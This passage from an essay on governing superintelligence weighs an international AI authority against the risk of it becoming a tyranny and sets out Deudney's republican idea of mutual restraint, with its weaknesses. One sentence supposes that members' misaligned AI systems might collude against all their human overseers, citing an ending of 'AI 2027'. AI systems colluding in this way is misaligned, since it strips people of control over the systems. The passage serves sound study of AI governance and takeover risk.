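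The authority could also become a permanent tyranny itself. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without the authority there is a 12 percent chance that an AI or its owners will establish a permanent tyranny, and that the authority would cut this to 4 percent. If every permanent tyranny were equally bad, the authority would be worth creating only if its own chance of becoming one were below 8 percent. Thiel would put that chance much higher, while someone who trusts international institutions more might put it at 1 or 2 percent. The two sides' real disagreement is about these probabilities. Nobody has good evidence for any of them, and calling one side legionnaires of the Antichrist doesn't help to settle the disagreement.

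If the authority created to prevent rule through AI builds superintelligence itself, its governing board could become the de facto world government that Forethought describes, ruling through that AI. An authority that could only inspect and shut down other people's projects would be safer, but it would need some way to enforce its decisions against a nuclear power.

Bostrom's parenthetical remark therefore supports less than it might seem to. An authority created in advance *could* be fairer, but that depends on who designs it. The great powers would probably insist on most of the votes, and poorer countries might then be dominated by a committee of those who had been ahead in the race instead of by its winner. They would still be better off if the committee had to bargain with them.

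### A republican alternative

Some political theorists want to avoid both a free-for-all between states and a single ruler above them. Daniel Deudney, whose argument about weapons Wendt borrowed, and Devanshu Singh proposed a republican alternative in 2024. "Republican" here refers to a tradition in which people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them.

On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any moment. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to AI, drawing on the theorists Quentin Skinner and Philip Pettit. It argues that technology companies have created a new form of unfreedom because governments can't keep up with them, and that people must have ways to hold both algorithms and their developers accountable. By the same reasoning, people would be unfree even under a benevolent AI that guaranteed everyone's security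 and otherwise left them alone, if nobody could overrule it.

Deudney set out the international side of this tradition in his 2007 book *Bounding Power*. He argues that people need protection both from violence where there is no government and from oppression by a government without limits. His remedy for both is mutual restraint, in which the members of a union bind one another and the institutions they share. His main example is the United States before the Civil War. The states gave up the right to make war on each other but kept their own militias, and the Constitution divided the federal government's powers so that no branch could easily take over.

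For superintelligence, this would mean that no government, company or common agency could train or use the most powerful systems alone. Several countries might each be able to shut a project down, as the founders could in MacAskill's plan. Inspectors could enter every data centre but would command no army, and courts could overrule them. Unlike Thiel's proposals, these rules would restrain a company as much as a world government, because the objection is to any unchecked power.

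The arrangement has obvious weaknesses. The American union broke down in 1861, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. Restraint also works best between parties of roughly similar strength, and a country with a clear lead in AI would have little reason to accept it. If many members could block a decision, the group might act too slowly in a takeoff that lasted weeks. And if the members' AI systems were misaligned in similar ways, those systems might work together against all the members, as the American and Chinese AIs do in one ending of *AI 2027*.

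It is also unclear how far mutual restraint differs from world government. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, asks whether protecting humanity as a whole would safeguard people or merely globalise power, and mutual restraint is meant to prevent the latter. But Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, lists Deudney among the writers who offer world government as a solution to nuclear risk. If the members of a republican union could neither leave nor build a rival AI in secret, and had a procedure for settling new disputes, the union would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Unlike the other singletons, it would have no one inside it who could give the orders alone.
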